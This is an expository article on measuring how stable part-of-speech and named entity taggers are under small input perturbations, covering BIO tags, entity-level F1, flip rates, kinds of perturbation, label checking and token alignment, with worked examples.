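# Measuring how stable sequence labelling models are when their input changes slightly

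## Sequence labelling and what it means for its output to be stable

Sequence labelling assigns one label to each token of a text, where a token is a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Programs that answer questions, link names to database entries or remove personal details from documents often start from these labels, so a wrong label can cause errors in later steps. Developers usually test a labelling model on a fixed set of texts that people have labelled by hand. This does not measure whether the labels would stay the same if the writer had mistyped a word, used a synonym or written about a different city.

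### Two tagging tasks and how to score them

Part-of-speech tagging gives each word its grammatical class. The textbook chapter *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "Janet will back the bill", which is labelled noun, auxiliary, verb, determiner and noun. A dictionary alone cannot do this, because "back" can take six different tags depending on the sentence. Most words in the vocabulary have only one possible tag, but the ambiguous ones are so common that they make up 55 to 67 per cent of running text in the two English corpora the chapter tabulates. English taggers still label about 97 per cent of tokens correctly, which is roughly human accuracy. Choosing each word's most frequent tag gets about 92 per cent right.

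Named entity recognition (NER) means finding the names in a text and giving each a type, such as person, place or organisation. The type depends on how the name is used. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, "Washington" refers to a person, a sports team, a city and a government. A name can also run over several words, so a model must decide where it begins and ends.

BIO tags turn entity recognition into a labelling task. B marks the first token of an entity, I marks the entity's other tokens, and O marks tokens outside any entity. B and I tags also include the entity's type, as in B-PER for the first token of a person's name, so n types give 2n + 1 possible tags. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes a benchmark with four types (persons, locations, organisations and a miscellaneous class), which makes nine tags. The benchmark's original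 files use an older variant, in which an entity's first token is tagged B only if the entity immediately follows another of the same type, and I otherwise. Anyone comparing tags from sources that use different variants therefore has to convert them to one scheme first.

The table below shows a sentence from the textbook chapter with its correct tags, next to an invented faulty output.

| Token | Correct tag | Faulty output |
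|---|---|---|
| Jane | B-PER | B-PER |
| Villanueva | I-PER | O |
| of | O | O |
| United | B-ORG | B-ORG |
| Airlines | I-ORG | I-ORG |
| Holding | I-ORG | I-ORG |
| discussed | O | O |
| the | O | O |
| Chicago | B-LOC | O |
| route | O | O |
| . | O | O |

Nine of the eleven tags are right, an accuracy of 82 per cent. Researchers seldom report that figure for NER. They use entity-level F1, which combines precision (the share of the entities a model reports that are correct) with recall (the share of the entities in the text that it finds). Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder count an entity as correct only if it matches the hand-made annotation exactly. The faulty output reports two entities, "Jane" and "United Airlines Holding", and only the second is correct, so precision is 1/2. The text contains three entities, so recall is 1/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

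F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.40

Cutting off "Villanueva" hurts twice here, because the model loses the real entity and also gets a penalty for reporting a wrong one.

BERT and similar neural models split rarer words into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary before processing them, so "Hyderabad" might enter the model as "Hyder" and "abad". Annotators, however, label whole words. A simple convention is to copy a word's label to all its pieces during training and to keep only the first piece's label when the model runs. A typo can therefore change how many pieces a word has and which piece decides its label.

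### A label that moves

*A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs* (Srinivasan and Vajjala, 2023) gives an example from a publicly available English model in the Flair software library. The original sentence comes from a football report: "It was the second costly blunder by Syria in four minutes." The model labels "Syria" a location. When "Hyderabad" replaces "Syria", the label changes to organisation. When "minutes" is also changed to "hours", the model labels "Hyderabad" a location.

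One of the two changes is better evidence than the other. A reader could defend either label for "Hyderabad". Srinivasan and Vajjala hold that all three sentences should carry the location label, since the original does, but the blunder was a team's, and the textbook gives "Washington" the organisation label in "Washington went up 2 games to 1", which uses a place name in the same way. The benchmark is also inconsistent here. In a cricket scorecard that Srinivasan and Vajjala quote, the correct labels make Tasmania a location and its opponent Victoria an organisation, and they concede that such labels are arguably ambiguous. The different labels for the "minutes" and "hours" sentences are harder to defend, because it is difficult to think of a reading on which Hyderabad is a team if the blunders came within four minutes and a city if they came within four hours. Whatever the right label is,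 it should be the same in both sentences. One sentence cannot show how often this happens, though F1 also fell on most of the altered test sets in the same study.

A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the input text, such as a typo, a synonym or a different name of the same type. "Small" can be defined in at least two ways. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) lists the allowed substitutes for each word, including the word itself, and permits any text built from those lists. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) instead permits any text whose distance from the original, on some chosen measure, is within a set limit.

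A perturbation is label-preserving if it leaves the correct labels unchanged. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) distinguishes this from preserving the meaning. Replacing "Syria" with "Hyderabad" changes what the sentence reports but, according to Srinivasan and Vajjala, not its labels. Conversely, rewriting "an Italian striker" as "a striker from Italy" keeps the meaning but changes the labels, because under the CoNLL-2003 rules the adjective "Italian" is a miscellaneous entity and "Italy" is a location.

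A flip occurs when the model labels a token differently in the original and perturbed texts. If f(x) is the list of labels that the model gives to text x, and x′ is the perturbed text, then token i flips when fᵢ(x′) ≠ fᵢ(x). This definition does not depend on the correct label. Flips are defined for a pair of texts, and a larger change between the two does not necessarily produce more flips. Compared with the Syria sentence, the version with "Hyderabad" and "minutes" contains a flip, while the version with "Hyderabad" and "hours" has none on that token, even though it changes two words.

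### Accuracy, stability and robustness

A model is accurate if its labels are correct, stable if its labels stay the same when the input changes slightly, and robust, in the usual sense, if its labels stay correct under such a change. The table uses the example of one token whose correct label is location both before and after a perturbation.

| Label before | Label after | Right before? | Stable? | Right after? |
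|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOC | LOC | yes | yes | yes |
| LOC | ORG | yes | no | no |
| ORG | ORG | no | yes | no |
| ORG | LOC | no | no | yes |
| ORG | PER | no | no | no |

Only the first row, where a correct label stays correct, shows full robustness. The third row is stable but useless, like a program that labels every token O, which would be perfectly stable under any perturbation but have an entity-level F1 of zero. In the fourth row, the perturbation corrects a mistake. Because such corrections can offset new errors, comparing scores can hide label changes. If 50 labels go from right to wrong and 50 others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 100 labels have changed.

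Accuracy limits how many predicted labels can change. If a token's correct label stays the same but the model's prediction flips, the model must be wrong in at least one version of the text. The share of tokens that flip therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates or be smaller than the difference between them. A part-of-speech tagger that is right on 97 per cent of tokens in both versions may flip on anywhere from 0 to 6 per cent of them, so two taggers with the same accuracy can differ in stability by up to 6 percentage points.

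Published definitions do not always distinguish these properties. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (2021), which studies programs that translate sentences into logical formulas, describes a robust parser as one that produces the correct formula with or without a perturbation. A few lines later, it describes a robust parser as one whose predictions do not vary under perturbations that keep the meaning. These descriptions agree if the parser's original output was correct. If it was wrong, the parser must change its output to meet the first description but keep it to meet the second. Under the survey's clearer formula, the model's output on the perturbed text should equal the correct label.

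Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, define a robust system more broadly, as one that performs consistently well when a change to the input should not affect the output and responds properly when it should. One of their perturbations changes a question about which planet is known as the "red" planet into one about which planet is not. If the output stays the same after such a change, it may be wrong. Stability is therefore desirable only when the perturbation preserves the correct labels, and the evidence that it does must come from outside the model.

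Stability can also be measured by how much a model's output probabilities change, not just by whether each token's label changes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* defines robustness in terms of correct behaviour and uses a separate stability measure for these shifts in probability. If a tagger's probability for "location" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the label stays the same but is much closer to changing.

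Stability has a large practical advantage over accuracy and robustness because it can be measured on unlabelled text. Counting flips only requires running the model twice, once on each version of the text.

### Why tagging is harder to measure than text classification

Text classification gives a whole text a single label, such as "positive" for a film review, so a stability test compares the label before the input changes with the label after. A sequence labelling model, or tagger, labels every token, and these labels depend on one another because the model uses the surrounding words to choose each one. Some taggers add a final layer called a conditional random field, which scores each label together with the one before it, so a change in one label can also change its neighbour. The labels from a 40-token sentence are therefore not 40 independent pieces of evidence.

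Most of the labels are also O. The English test set of CoNLL-2003 has 46,435 tokens and 5,648 entities, so even if the average entity were two tokens long, about three quarters of the tokens would lie outside any entity. Suppose a perturbation damages one entity in ten by changing the label of one token in each. About 565 labels would change, which is only 1.2 per cent of all tokens and seems minor even though a tenth of the entities are now wrong.

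Because an entity can span several tokens, token counts and entity counts can rank the same two models differently. If "United Airlines Holding" changes from organisation to location, three token labels change, although a person would call this one mistake. If only "Holding" drops out of the entity, one token label changes, but the exact-match rule still counts the whole name as lost.

The last difficulty is that changing one word can sometimes change the correct label of another, as well as the label the model predicts (as "hours" did for "Hyderabad"). "Washington" stands for a team in "Washington won the series", but more naturally for a city in "Washington hosted the series". *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (2020), which covers part-of-speech tagging and the analysis of sentence structure, argues that small perturbations typically leave the label of a whole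 text unchanged but may very likely change the correct output in tasks like these. If a substitution left each correct label intact with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others, all the labels of a twenty-token sentence would survive only 82 per cent of the time. Independence is a crude assumption, but a perturbation that preserves the correct label of a review clearly cannot be assumed to preserve the correct tags in a sentence.

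To measure stability, the experimenter therefore chooses the changes to the input, checks that the correct labels still apply after them, compares the model's labels before and after, and scores each change. The experimenter also decides whether to sample changes, search for the worst one or prove that no permitted change does harm, and then combines the token scores into one number. Results for actual taggers mean little until the experimenter has distinguished real differences from chance.

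## Choosing the changes and checking that the correct labels survive them

No study can try every way of changing a sentence, and different kinds of change expose different weaknesses. The table shows five common kinds applied to an invented sentence, "Toyota opened a plant in Chicago", in which "Toyota" is B-ORG, "Chicago" is B-LOC and every other token is O.

| Kind of change | Changed sentence | Correct entity tags afterwards |
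|---|---|---|
| Character noise | Toyota opened a plant in Chciago | Toyota B-ORG, Chciago B-LOC |
| Capitals and punctuation | toyota opened a plant in chicago | toyota B-ORG, chicago B-LOC |
| Synonyms around the entities | Toyota launched a factory in Chicago | Toyota B-ORG, Chicago B-LOC |
| Another entity of the same type | Toyota opened a plant in New Delhi | Toyota B-ORG, New B-LOC, Delhi I-LOC |
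| Syntax or style | A plant in Chicago was opened by Toyota | Chicago B-LOC, Toyota B-ORG |

The entity types stay the same throughout, but the list of tags changes. "New Delhi" needs one more tag than "Chicago", and the passive sentence puts both entities in new positions, so the experimenter has to record which old token corresponds to which new one before comparing labels.

### What each kind of change shows

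*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes typing and scanning errors as common in the text that large language models receive. Moradi and Samwald imitate typing errors by inserting, deleting, doubling or swapping letters, or by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. A scanner might instead turn "Birmingham" into "Birrningham". These errors test whether a tagger still recognises a word when its spelling, and often its division into word pieces, has changed. The correct labels mostly survive because people can usually work out the intended word, but swapping two letters can turn "Paris" into "Pairs". A lost space causes more trouble because "inChicago" is a single token that is part preposition and part city, and BIO tags offer no correct label for it.

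Changing capitals shows how far a tagger relies on them to recognise names. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests covering 17 kinds of change, puts capitals into lower case and the reverse, alternates the two within a word, or capitalises everything. It also adds or changes punctuation marks. Even these small edits can remove the only evidence for a label. "She loves Turkey" is about a country, while "she loves turkey" is more likely about food. A comma between "Jane" and "Villanueva" can make one person's name read as two people.

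Replacing the words around an entity shows how much the tagger's label depends on context. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, illustrate this with "The Republic of China bought flowers", where the correct tags for the name are B-LOC, I-LOC and I-LOC. In their example of a partly successful attack, "purchased" replaces "bought" and the model then labels only "China" a location. This is an error, because the correct labels are the same for both verbs. Other verb changes are more likely to alter the correct label, as "Washington won" and "Washington hosted" showed. *RockNER* (2021) deliberately chooses less familiar words. A language model predicts a hidden context word, and the replacement comes from the predictions ranked between 100 and 200, which should fit the grammar but be unusual in the tagger's training data.

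Replacing the entity but keeping its context shows whether the tagger can handle a name it has seldom or never seen. Dirkson and colleagues draw 50 candidate replacements at random from all the entities of the same type in their data. The new sentence may be false, as when "China" replaces "Japan" in "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", but they argue that a tagger should still recognise a country there. *Entity-Switched Datasets* (2020) describes two altered versions of the English CoNLL-2003 test set, one with Indian people, places and organisations and one with Vietnamese ones. Its procedure leaves miscellaneous entities unchanged because they seldom belong to one country, and uses the same new name throughout a document where possible. Organisations are the hardest to replace because many of them suit only certain contexts. For example, a central bank would not fit in a sentence about a team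 winning a football match.

Rewriting a sentence's syntax or style shows whether a model's labels depend on word order or on a formal register. Otmakhova and colleagues turn active verbs into passive ones, swap two entities, add a word with "and" or "or", and rewrite sentences in casual English or Singlish, the creole spoken in Singapore. Freer rewriting creates more chances to drop a name, add one or turn "Italy" into "Italian". It may also be a milder test than changing the surface of the text. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models on general benchmarks and found that paraphrases written by a language model lowered performance less than surface changes did, and occasionally improved the results of models with public weights. This may be because such paraphrases replace awkward human wording with the kind of prose that models handle best.

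### Automatic checks

Dirkson and colleagues filter their synonyms in several steps. They start from word vectors, lists of numbers that place related words close together, and measure the similarity of two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For each word, the method collects up to 50 neighbours with a similarity above 0.5. For example, "obtained" passes as a substitute for "bought", but "forfeited" does not. The substitute must also have the same part of speech as the original. The method then converts the old and new sentences into vectors with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model for comparing sentences, and discards the change if their similarity is below 0.8.

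Each step lets some bad changes through. Dirkson and colleagues read the output and found "surfed" replaced with "paddled" in "surfed the Internet". The part-of-speech filter failed to reject "openness" as a replacement for "open", probably because "open" can be more than one part of speech.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how often replacement words keep the original sense in news stories that a program sorts by topic. They examined 26,600 words that a widely used attack had replaced using WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Only 20.2 per cent of the replacements had the sense of the original word. Another 75.4 per cent were synonyms of some other sense, like "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". The true share of good replacements may be higher, for two reasons. The sample contained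 only texts that had fooled the classifier, and a search that runs until something fools the classifier tends to end on odd words. Chiang and Lee also identified the original sense with an automatic tool, which makes mistakes.

Chiang and Lee's tests of the filters do not depend on that sample in the same way. Word-vector similarity scored 0.98 at separating true synonyms from antonyms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.63 at separating true synonyms from synonyms of another sense. Sentence similarity did worse. It still averaged roughly 0.8 or higher after they replaced up to ten words with random common words, and antonym replacements scored about as high as synonym replacements. A grammar checker also missed most errors, reporting an average of 0.97 per sentence when they had put an average of 4.37 verbs into a wrong form.

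These filters all try to preserve meaning, but a tagger's test sentences only need to keep their labels, so a synonym in the wrong sense may not matter. "She paddled the Internet" is nonsense, but every token keeps its tag. A wrong sense does harm when it changes how a name is used. In "Chelsea drew on Saturday", Chelsea is a football club. "Sketched" is a synonym of "drew" in another sense, and in "Chelsea sketched on Saturday", Chelsea is a person. A high similarity score would not rule out this kind of label change.

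An edit-distance limit has a similar weakness. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Changing "Syria" to "Syrian" takes one edit but changes the correct label, as with "Italy" and "Italian". Changing "Syria" to "Hyderabad" takes six edits but, in Srinivasan and Vajjala's view, does not change the label. The limit is useful for checking that a change was no larger than intended, but it gives no evidence about whether the correct labels stayed the same.

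Replacing an entity with another of the same type is also a less reliable way to keep the label correct when the type is broad. Dirkson and colleagues' program replaced "U.S." with "Tavildara", a village in Tajikistan. Both are locations, but villages do not sign treaties or impose sanctions as countries do, so a reader who has never heard of Tavildara might reasonably take it for an organisation in a sentence about either. *Entity-Switched Datasets* reduces the problem by replacing villages with villages, cities with cities and provinces with provinces. Dirkson and colleagues did not have this problem with narrower types such as diseases and chemicals, where one anti-epileptic drug replaced another. They also count "Clinton" as a close replacement for "Washington" in "Washington administration", but this is doubtful because "Washington" could mean the city and "Clinton" is more naturally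 a person.

### Asking people

People can check directly whether the labels are still correct, if they are asked to. Dirkson and colleagues asked four doctoral students with a background in linguistics to rate the grammar of sentences on a five-point scale. Two of them judged CoNLL-2003 sentences, and their average ratings fell after changes to the context, from 3.51 to 3.05 for one and from 4.34 to 3.68 for the other. Replacing the entities made no significant difference. These ratings show that most sentences stayed acceptable, but not whether the labels were still correct.

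Moradi and Samwald came closer to checking whether the correct labels survive. They gave 20 people the original and changed versions of texts from five language tasks, including NER. For changes the researchers expected to be harmless (all the character noise, repeated words, and wrong verb numbers or tenses), participants judged that 94 per cent of the texts were understandable and kept their meaning. For the other changes (deleted words, synonyms, negations and shuffled words), only 39 per cent of the texts were still meaningful and consistent with their label, 12 per cent were meaningful but needed a new label, and 49 per cent no longer made sense.

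In their main experiments, Moradi and Samwald therefore corrected or discarded texts by hand for deletions, synonyms and negations. This took about a minute per text, and they continued until they had 200 texts for each dataset. They did not do this for shuffled words, although they had put shuffling in the risky group in their own study. Some of the fall in F1 they report for shuffled sentences may come from text that nobody could label properly.

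### How FLUKE's test data came about

*FLUKE* gives the most complete account of how to combine these checks. For NER, Otmakhova and colleagues drew random sentences from the test set of Few-NERD, a collection of Wikipedia sentences with eight broad entity types. They wrote a prompt template for each kind of change and had OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o make the changes. To vary the results, they spread the sentences over subtypes, such as different forms of negation, and inserted a randomly chosen item, such as a country, into some prompts. They then discarded any new version whose Levenshtein distance from the original was larger than expected.

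Annotators recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants, checked the samples in two rounds, with four annotators per sample. In the first round, they saw the instruction and both versions, and judged whether GPT-4o had made the right change and whether the result was fluent. The researchers mixed in four control questions and removed anyone who failed more than one or chose the same answer too often, which left at least two judgements per sample. They kept a sample only if a majority approved it, and the annotator who had done better on the control questions broke any tie.

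The paper gives pass rates for 14 tests, and in ten of them between 72 and 93 per cent of samples passed. Casual style had the highest pass rate. Derivation, which replaces a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix, had the lowest, at 50 per cent. When two entities were swapped, 59 per cent of samples passed. GPT-4o's changes therefore needed checking even when the operation was easy to describe.

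In the second round, annotators labelled the changed sentences without seeing the original labels. They could choose "Not sure", and the researchers rejected samples that received this answer. Otherwise, the majority label became the new correct label. About 100 instances per test remained for each task, or 1,700 for each classification task. The annotation cost 7,233 euros in total.

The blind relabelling mattered a great deal for NER because the correct answer often changed. It changed in every sample of two tests, one that replaced names with names from under-represented regions and one that added a word with "and" or "or". It also changed in 94 per cent of samples when two entities swapped places. This is probably partly because an NER answer lists the names as well as their types, so any new name changes the answer even if its type is the same. Additions can also create a new entity.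 If "Toyota opened a plant" becomes "Toyota and Honda opened a plant", "Honda" needs a B-ORG tag. An experimenter who copied the old tags and gave the added words O would count a tagger's correct B-ORG as an error.

However, the new NER labels are less certain than those for the other tasks. Majority agreement in the second round was 59 to 67 per cent for the three NER tests, compared with 79 to 91 per cent for sentiment, contradictions in dialogue and pronoun reference. Labelling every name in a sentence is harder than choosing between positive and negative. A small difference in score on the NER tests could come from the annotation.

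### When the truth changes, a flip may be correct

The flip rate, which is the share of comparisons that are flips, also counts labels that a model was right to change, unless someone removes them. Let q be the share of comparisons in which the correct label changed, and let F₀ and F₁ be the flip rates where it stayed the same and where it changed. The observed flip rate is then

F = (1 − q) F₀ + q F₁

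Suppose that q is 12 per cent, to borrow Moradi and Samwald's figure for the risky changes, and that a tagger has an observed flip rate of 20 per cent. If the tagger changed its label every time the correct label changed, F₁ is 1 and F₀ is (0.20 − 0.12) / 0.88, or about 9 per cent. More than half of the observed flips were then correct behaviour. On the same data, a perfect tagger would have a flip rate of 12 per cent and would look less stable than a program that labels everything O, which would have a flip rate of zero.

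When a change to the input makes the original labels wrong, an experimenter can drop the comparison, which suits a flip rate, or replace the labels, which suits a score based on correctness. Otmakhova and colleagues use a score of the second kind, which records whether the model's answer was right before and after the change. A study should report how many comparisons it dropped or relabelled. The problem gets worse if a program searches for damaging changes, as Dirkson and colleagues' does, because making the original labels wrong is among the easiest ways to make a model's answer count as an error.

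### A common catalogue of changes

Two studies that report results "under typos" may have made quite different typos. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a free software library from IBM Research that is meant to fix this with 68 named perturbations in 11 families. The rule-based perturbations always return the same result for the same text, settings and random seed, but those that use a language model, such as paraphrases, can vary between runs. Each call applies exactly one perturbation. Users can apply several in a row, but the order matters. For example, capitalising "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld". The library can also run ten perturbations from *Brittlebench*, so that later studies can reproduce them.

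To test whether the changes preserve meaning, Tran had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compare 313 pairs of original and changed texts. The average rate of "same meaning" verdicts was 0.67 for changes that the library classes as natural and meaning-preserving, and 0.15 for those it marks as changing the content, such as hidden instructions. Rates varied widely between families. They were 1.00 for layout changes, padding and equivalent ways of writing dates or quotation marks, and 0.74 for word-level changes such as typos, synonyms and missing words.

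Tran also recorded the edit distance of each pair, because a "same meaning" verdict is not very informative if the text barely changed. Edit distance was fairly independent of the judge's verdicts (rank correlation −0.37), while a vector-based similarity score mostly duplicated them.

The figures are still only a demonstration, as Tran acknowledges, because they come from six input texts. The judge may also be lenient, since it accepted a pair in which "What is the capital of France" had become a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". The library also returns the changed text without labels. Several perturbations merge, split or remove words, so anyone using it for tagging has to transfer the tags to the new text and check them. An "uppercase everything" perturbation may keep the meaning of a question but remove the evidence that "Turkey" is a country.

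### Stating how strong a change is

A drop in F1 is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the text changed, and studies report the amount of change in incompatible units. Moradi and Samwald set the maximum number of perturbations per text in advance, from one to four. Dirkson and colleagues measure the percentage of words outside the entities that their program had changed by the time it fooled the model. This averaged 15.6 per cent for CoNLL-2003, and a lower percentage means that the model was easier to fool.

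Edit rates reported in different units can be partly converted. The 3,453 sentences of the CoNLL-2003 test set average about 13.4 tokens, so editing one word per sentence changes about 7.4 per cent of the words. In a 40-token sentence, one edit would change 2.5 per cent. The test set has about 1.6 entities per sentence, which at two tokens each would cover roughly a quarter of the text. One random edit per sentence would then touch an entity in about one sentence in four, or some 15 edits per 100 entities. An experiment that replaces every entity makes 100 replacements per 100 entities. Because most of the random typos never touch a name, a smaller F1 drop from typos than from replaced entities would not show that taggers tolerate typos better than new names.

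Different types of change can also do different amounts of damage at the same numerical level. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) uses graded levels, including 30, 50, 70 and 100 for typos. On primary-school maths problems, the language model Qwen3-30B had an accuracy of 0.94 on clean text, 0.72 with shuffling at level 30, and 0.48 with typos at level 30. With typos at level 100, its accuracy fell to 0.01. Results at more than one level are needed to show whether a model fails gradually or suddenly.

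For taggers, a usable description gives the kind of edit, the average number actually made per word, per sentence and per entity, and whether the edits fell inside entities, next to them or elsewhere. For rewrites, where separate edits are hard to count, it helps to add the edit distance divided by the length of the text. A description such as "one swapped pair of letters per sentence, 7 per cent of words, none inside an entity" fits on one line and lets another group repeat the test at the same strength.

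## Comparing labels before and after, and scoring each change

To count flips, the experimenter first has to match the tokens of the changed text with those of the original. Matching by position works after a typo or a one-word synonym, because every word keeps its place, but it fails when a change adds, removes, splits or joins words. Suppose a tagger correctly labels "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich yesterday" as B-PER, I-PER, O, B-ORG, O, B-LOC and O. The experimenter then adds "Reportedly" at the start, and the tagger labels it O and leaves the other seven words' labels unchanged. A program that matches by position would compare "Maria" with "Reportedly", "Lopez" with "Maria" and so on, and would count seven flips in seven tokens even though no word's label changed.

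### Matching tokens

One way to avoid the problem is to use only changes that keep the number of tokens the same. *NAT* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2020), a study of taggers on noisy text, alters the characters of each token separately, so each noisy token keeps the correct label of the original token. It assumes that a reader can still infer the label if no more than about 20 per cent of the characters are wrong.

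For other changes, the most reliable method is to record each edit as the program makes it. A word's character offset is the number of characters before it in the text. "Siemens" has an offset of 19, and inserting "Reportedly" and a space before it adds 11 characters, so its new offset is 30. An edit shifts the offset of every later word by the length of the new wording minus the length of the old. TextFlint, a software library for robustness tests, stores a sentence's text and BIO tags in one object and provides basic edit operations on that object, so the tags can change together with the words.

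A language model that rewrites a sentence usually leaves no such record. The experimenter can then align the two versions by Levenshtein distance, this time counting whole tokens instead of characters. Let D(i, j) be the smallest number of edits that turns the first i tokens of the original into the first j tokens of the new version. Then

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + s }

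where s is 0 if the i-th and j-th tokens are identical and 1 if they differ. The three options delete a token, insert a token, or pair two tokens. A program fills in these values from the start of the sentence and then traces the cheapest route back from the end, and the pairs along that route are the matched tokens. Namysl and colleagues align characters by the same distance to estimate how often one character turns into another in real noisy text.

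Two alignments can require the same number of edits. When "last week" replaces "yesterday", the program may pair "yesterday" with either new word. This is harmless because both should be O. If "New Delhi" replaces "Munich", however, pairing "Munich" with "Delhi" makes a correct I-LOC look like a flip from B-LOC. It is safer to match the whole old phrase with the whole new one and check whether the tagger still finds one location there. Aligning by fewest edits also cannot follow words that change places. In "A plant in Chicago was opened by Toyota", it would keep "a plant in Chicago" and treat "Toyota" as deleted from the start and added at the end. Matching names by their spelling solves this unless the same name occurs twice.

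Some tokens, like "Reportedly", have no counterpart, so their labels cannot flip and they do not belong in a flip rate. They need a separate count, because the flip rate would miss an error such as the tagger labelling "Reportedly" a person.

### From word pieces and lists to one label per word

Word pieces are a poor unit for comparing labels, because typos change how words split and even an unchanged word can split in several ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution", which can be a single piece or the four pieces "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". In the paper's tests on multiple-choice tasks, a small Llama model lost 29.8 per cent of its accuracy when randomly chosen splits replaced the usual ones, although the text was unchanged.

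The experimenter therefore reduces the pieces' labels to one label per word, and the choice of rule can affect whether a word's label counts as flipped. Suppose "siemens" splits into three pieces that the tagger labels O, B-ORG and I-ORG. Keeping the first piece's label gives O, while a majority vote on the entity type gives ORG. Either rule works, but the experimenter must use the same one for both versions of the text and for every model in the comparison.

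Extra word pieces can also push words past the model's input limit. DaCy's *Robustness and Biases*, which reports tests of Danish taggers, notes that NERDA accepts only 128 word pieces and cuts off the rest, which happens with long texts and with high rates of typing errors. If a script fills the missing labels with O, every entity beyond the limit appears to flip. It helps to count missing labels separately, because they are a real failure for someone using the tagger but don't show whether it can label misspelt words.

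A large language model used as a tagger often writes a list of names and types, such as "Siemens: organisation", without positions. A program then has to find each name in the text, label its first token B and any others I, and label everything else O. This is ambiguous when a name is repeated. For "Washington flew to Washington", a list with one person and one location does not show which is which, and matching the list in order is only a guess. If a typo turns "Munich" into "Muncih" in the text and the model still lists "Munich", an exact search finds nothing and the program records O, although the model found the city. A search that tolerates two edits would recover the name but could also match the wrong word. The share of listed names that the program could not place, before and after the change, shows how many apparent label flips may come from the matching.

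### Is a change from I-PER to B-PER a flip?

If the tagger stops labelling "Maria" as part of the name "Maria Lopez", the tag for "Lopez" changes from I-PER to B-PER only because "Lopez" is now the first word of the name. Comparing full tags counts two flips for what a person would call one mistake, while comparing only the types counts one. But only the B and I prefixes distinguish one long name from two adjacent names, so comparing types would miss a tagger that starts splitting one person's name into two.

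Whether a label counts as changed can even depend on the tagging scheme. In the older variant of BIO used in the CoNLL-2003 files, "Lopez" would be I-PER both times, so its label would not flip. The BIOES scheme, described by Namysl and colleagues, has extra tags for the last token of an entity and for single-token entities, so "Lopez" would change from E-PER to S-PER. A study should therefore state which comparison and which scheme it uses. The calculations below compare full BIO tags unless they mention types.

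### A worked example

The table gives invented results for five changes to the sentence about Maria Lopez. Each column heading shows the new wording, and bold type marks a flip. The example assumes annotators have confirmed that the original labels still apply after every change, though "entered" is doubtful because people also enter buildings.

| Token | Original | 1: "joinde" | 2: "entered" | 3: "last week" | 4: "siemens" | 5: "Augsburg" | Flip rate |
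|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | B-PER | **O** | B-PER | B-PER | B-PER | B-PER | 0.2 |
| Lopez | I-PER | **B-PER** | I-PER | I-PER | I-PER | I-PER | 0.2 (types only: 0) |
| joined | O | O | O | O | O | O | 0 |
| Siemens | B-ORG | B-ORG | **B-LOC** | B-ORG | **O** | B-ORG | 0.4 |
| in | O | O | O | O | O | O | 0 |
| Munich | B-LOC | B-LOC | B-LOC | B-LOC | B-LOC | **B-ORG** | 0.2 |
| yesterday | O | O | O | O | O | O | 0 |

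The last column is the per-token flip rate. For token i and K changes x₁ to x_K, it is

rᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ 1[fᵢ(xₖ) ≠ fᵢ(x)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. "Siemens" has a different label in two of the five columns, so its rate is 2/5. The two words of "last week" count together as the counterpart of "yesterday", and both are O.

With five changes, the rate can only move in steps of 0.2. One more flip would put "Munich" level with "Siemens", so this table is not enough to conclude that the label for "Siemens" is less stable. The rate also doesn't show where the edit was. "Maria" flipped because of a typo in the verb, which suggests that its label depended on that word. "Munich" flipped when it was replaced with a different city, so the new name may be the cause. "Siemens" flipped once when it was edited and once when another word was. Separate rates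 for edited and untouched tokens would distinguish these cases.

### What the changes cost in F1

The F1 drop measures damage to entities. A short form of entity-level F1 makes it easy to calculate:

F1 = 2T / (M + G)

T is the number of correct entities the tagger reports, M is the total number it reports, and G is the number in the text. The original sentence has G = 3, and the tagger finds all three and reports no others, so its F1 is 1.

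| Change | Flips | T | M | F1 after | F1 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "joinde" | 2 (types only: 1) | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2: "entered" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3: "last week" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4: "siemens" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5: "Augsburg" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The first change flips two tokens and the second flips one, but they receive the same penalty because each makes one entity wrong. The fourth receives a smaller penalty because the tagger misses an entity without predicting a false one in its place. Whether this difference is sensible depends on the use. A program that removes names from medical records would leak a name whose label becomes O, but might still remove one labelled with the wrong type.

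Studies more often add up T, M and G over all sentences and calculate one F1 for the whole test set. Namysl and colleagues do this for the original texts and for versions with scanning errors and misspellings. Because their program draws the errors at random, they repeat each experiment five times and report the mean and standard deviation.

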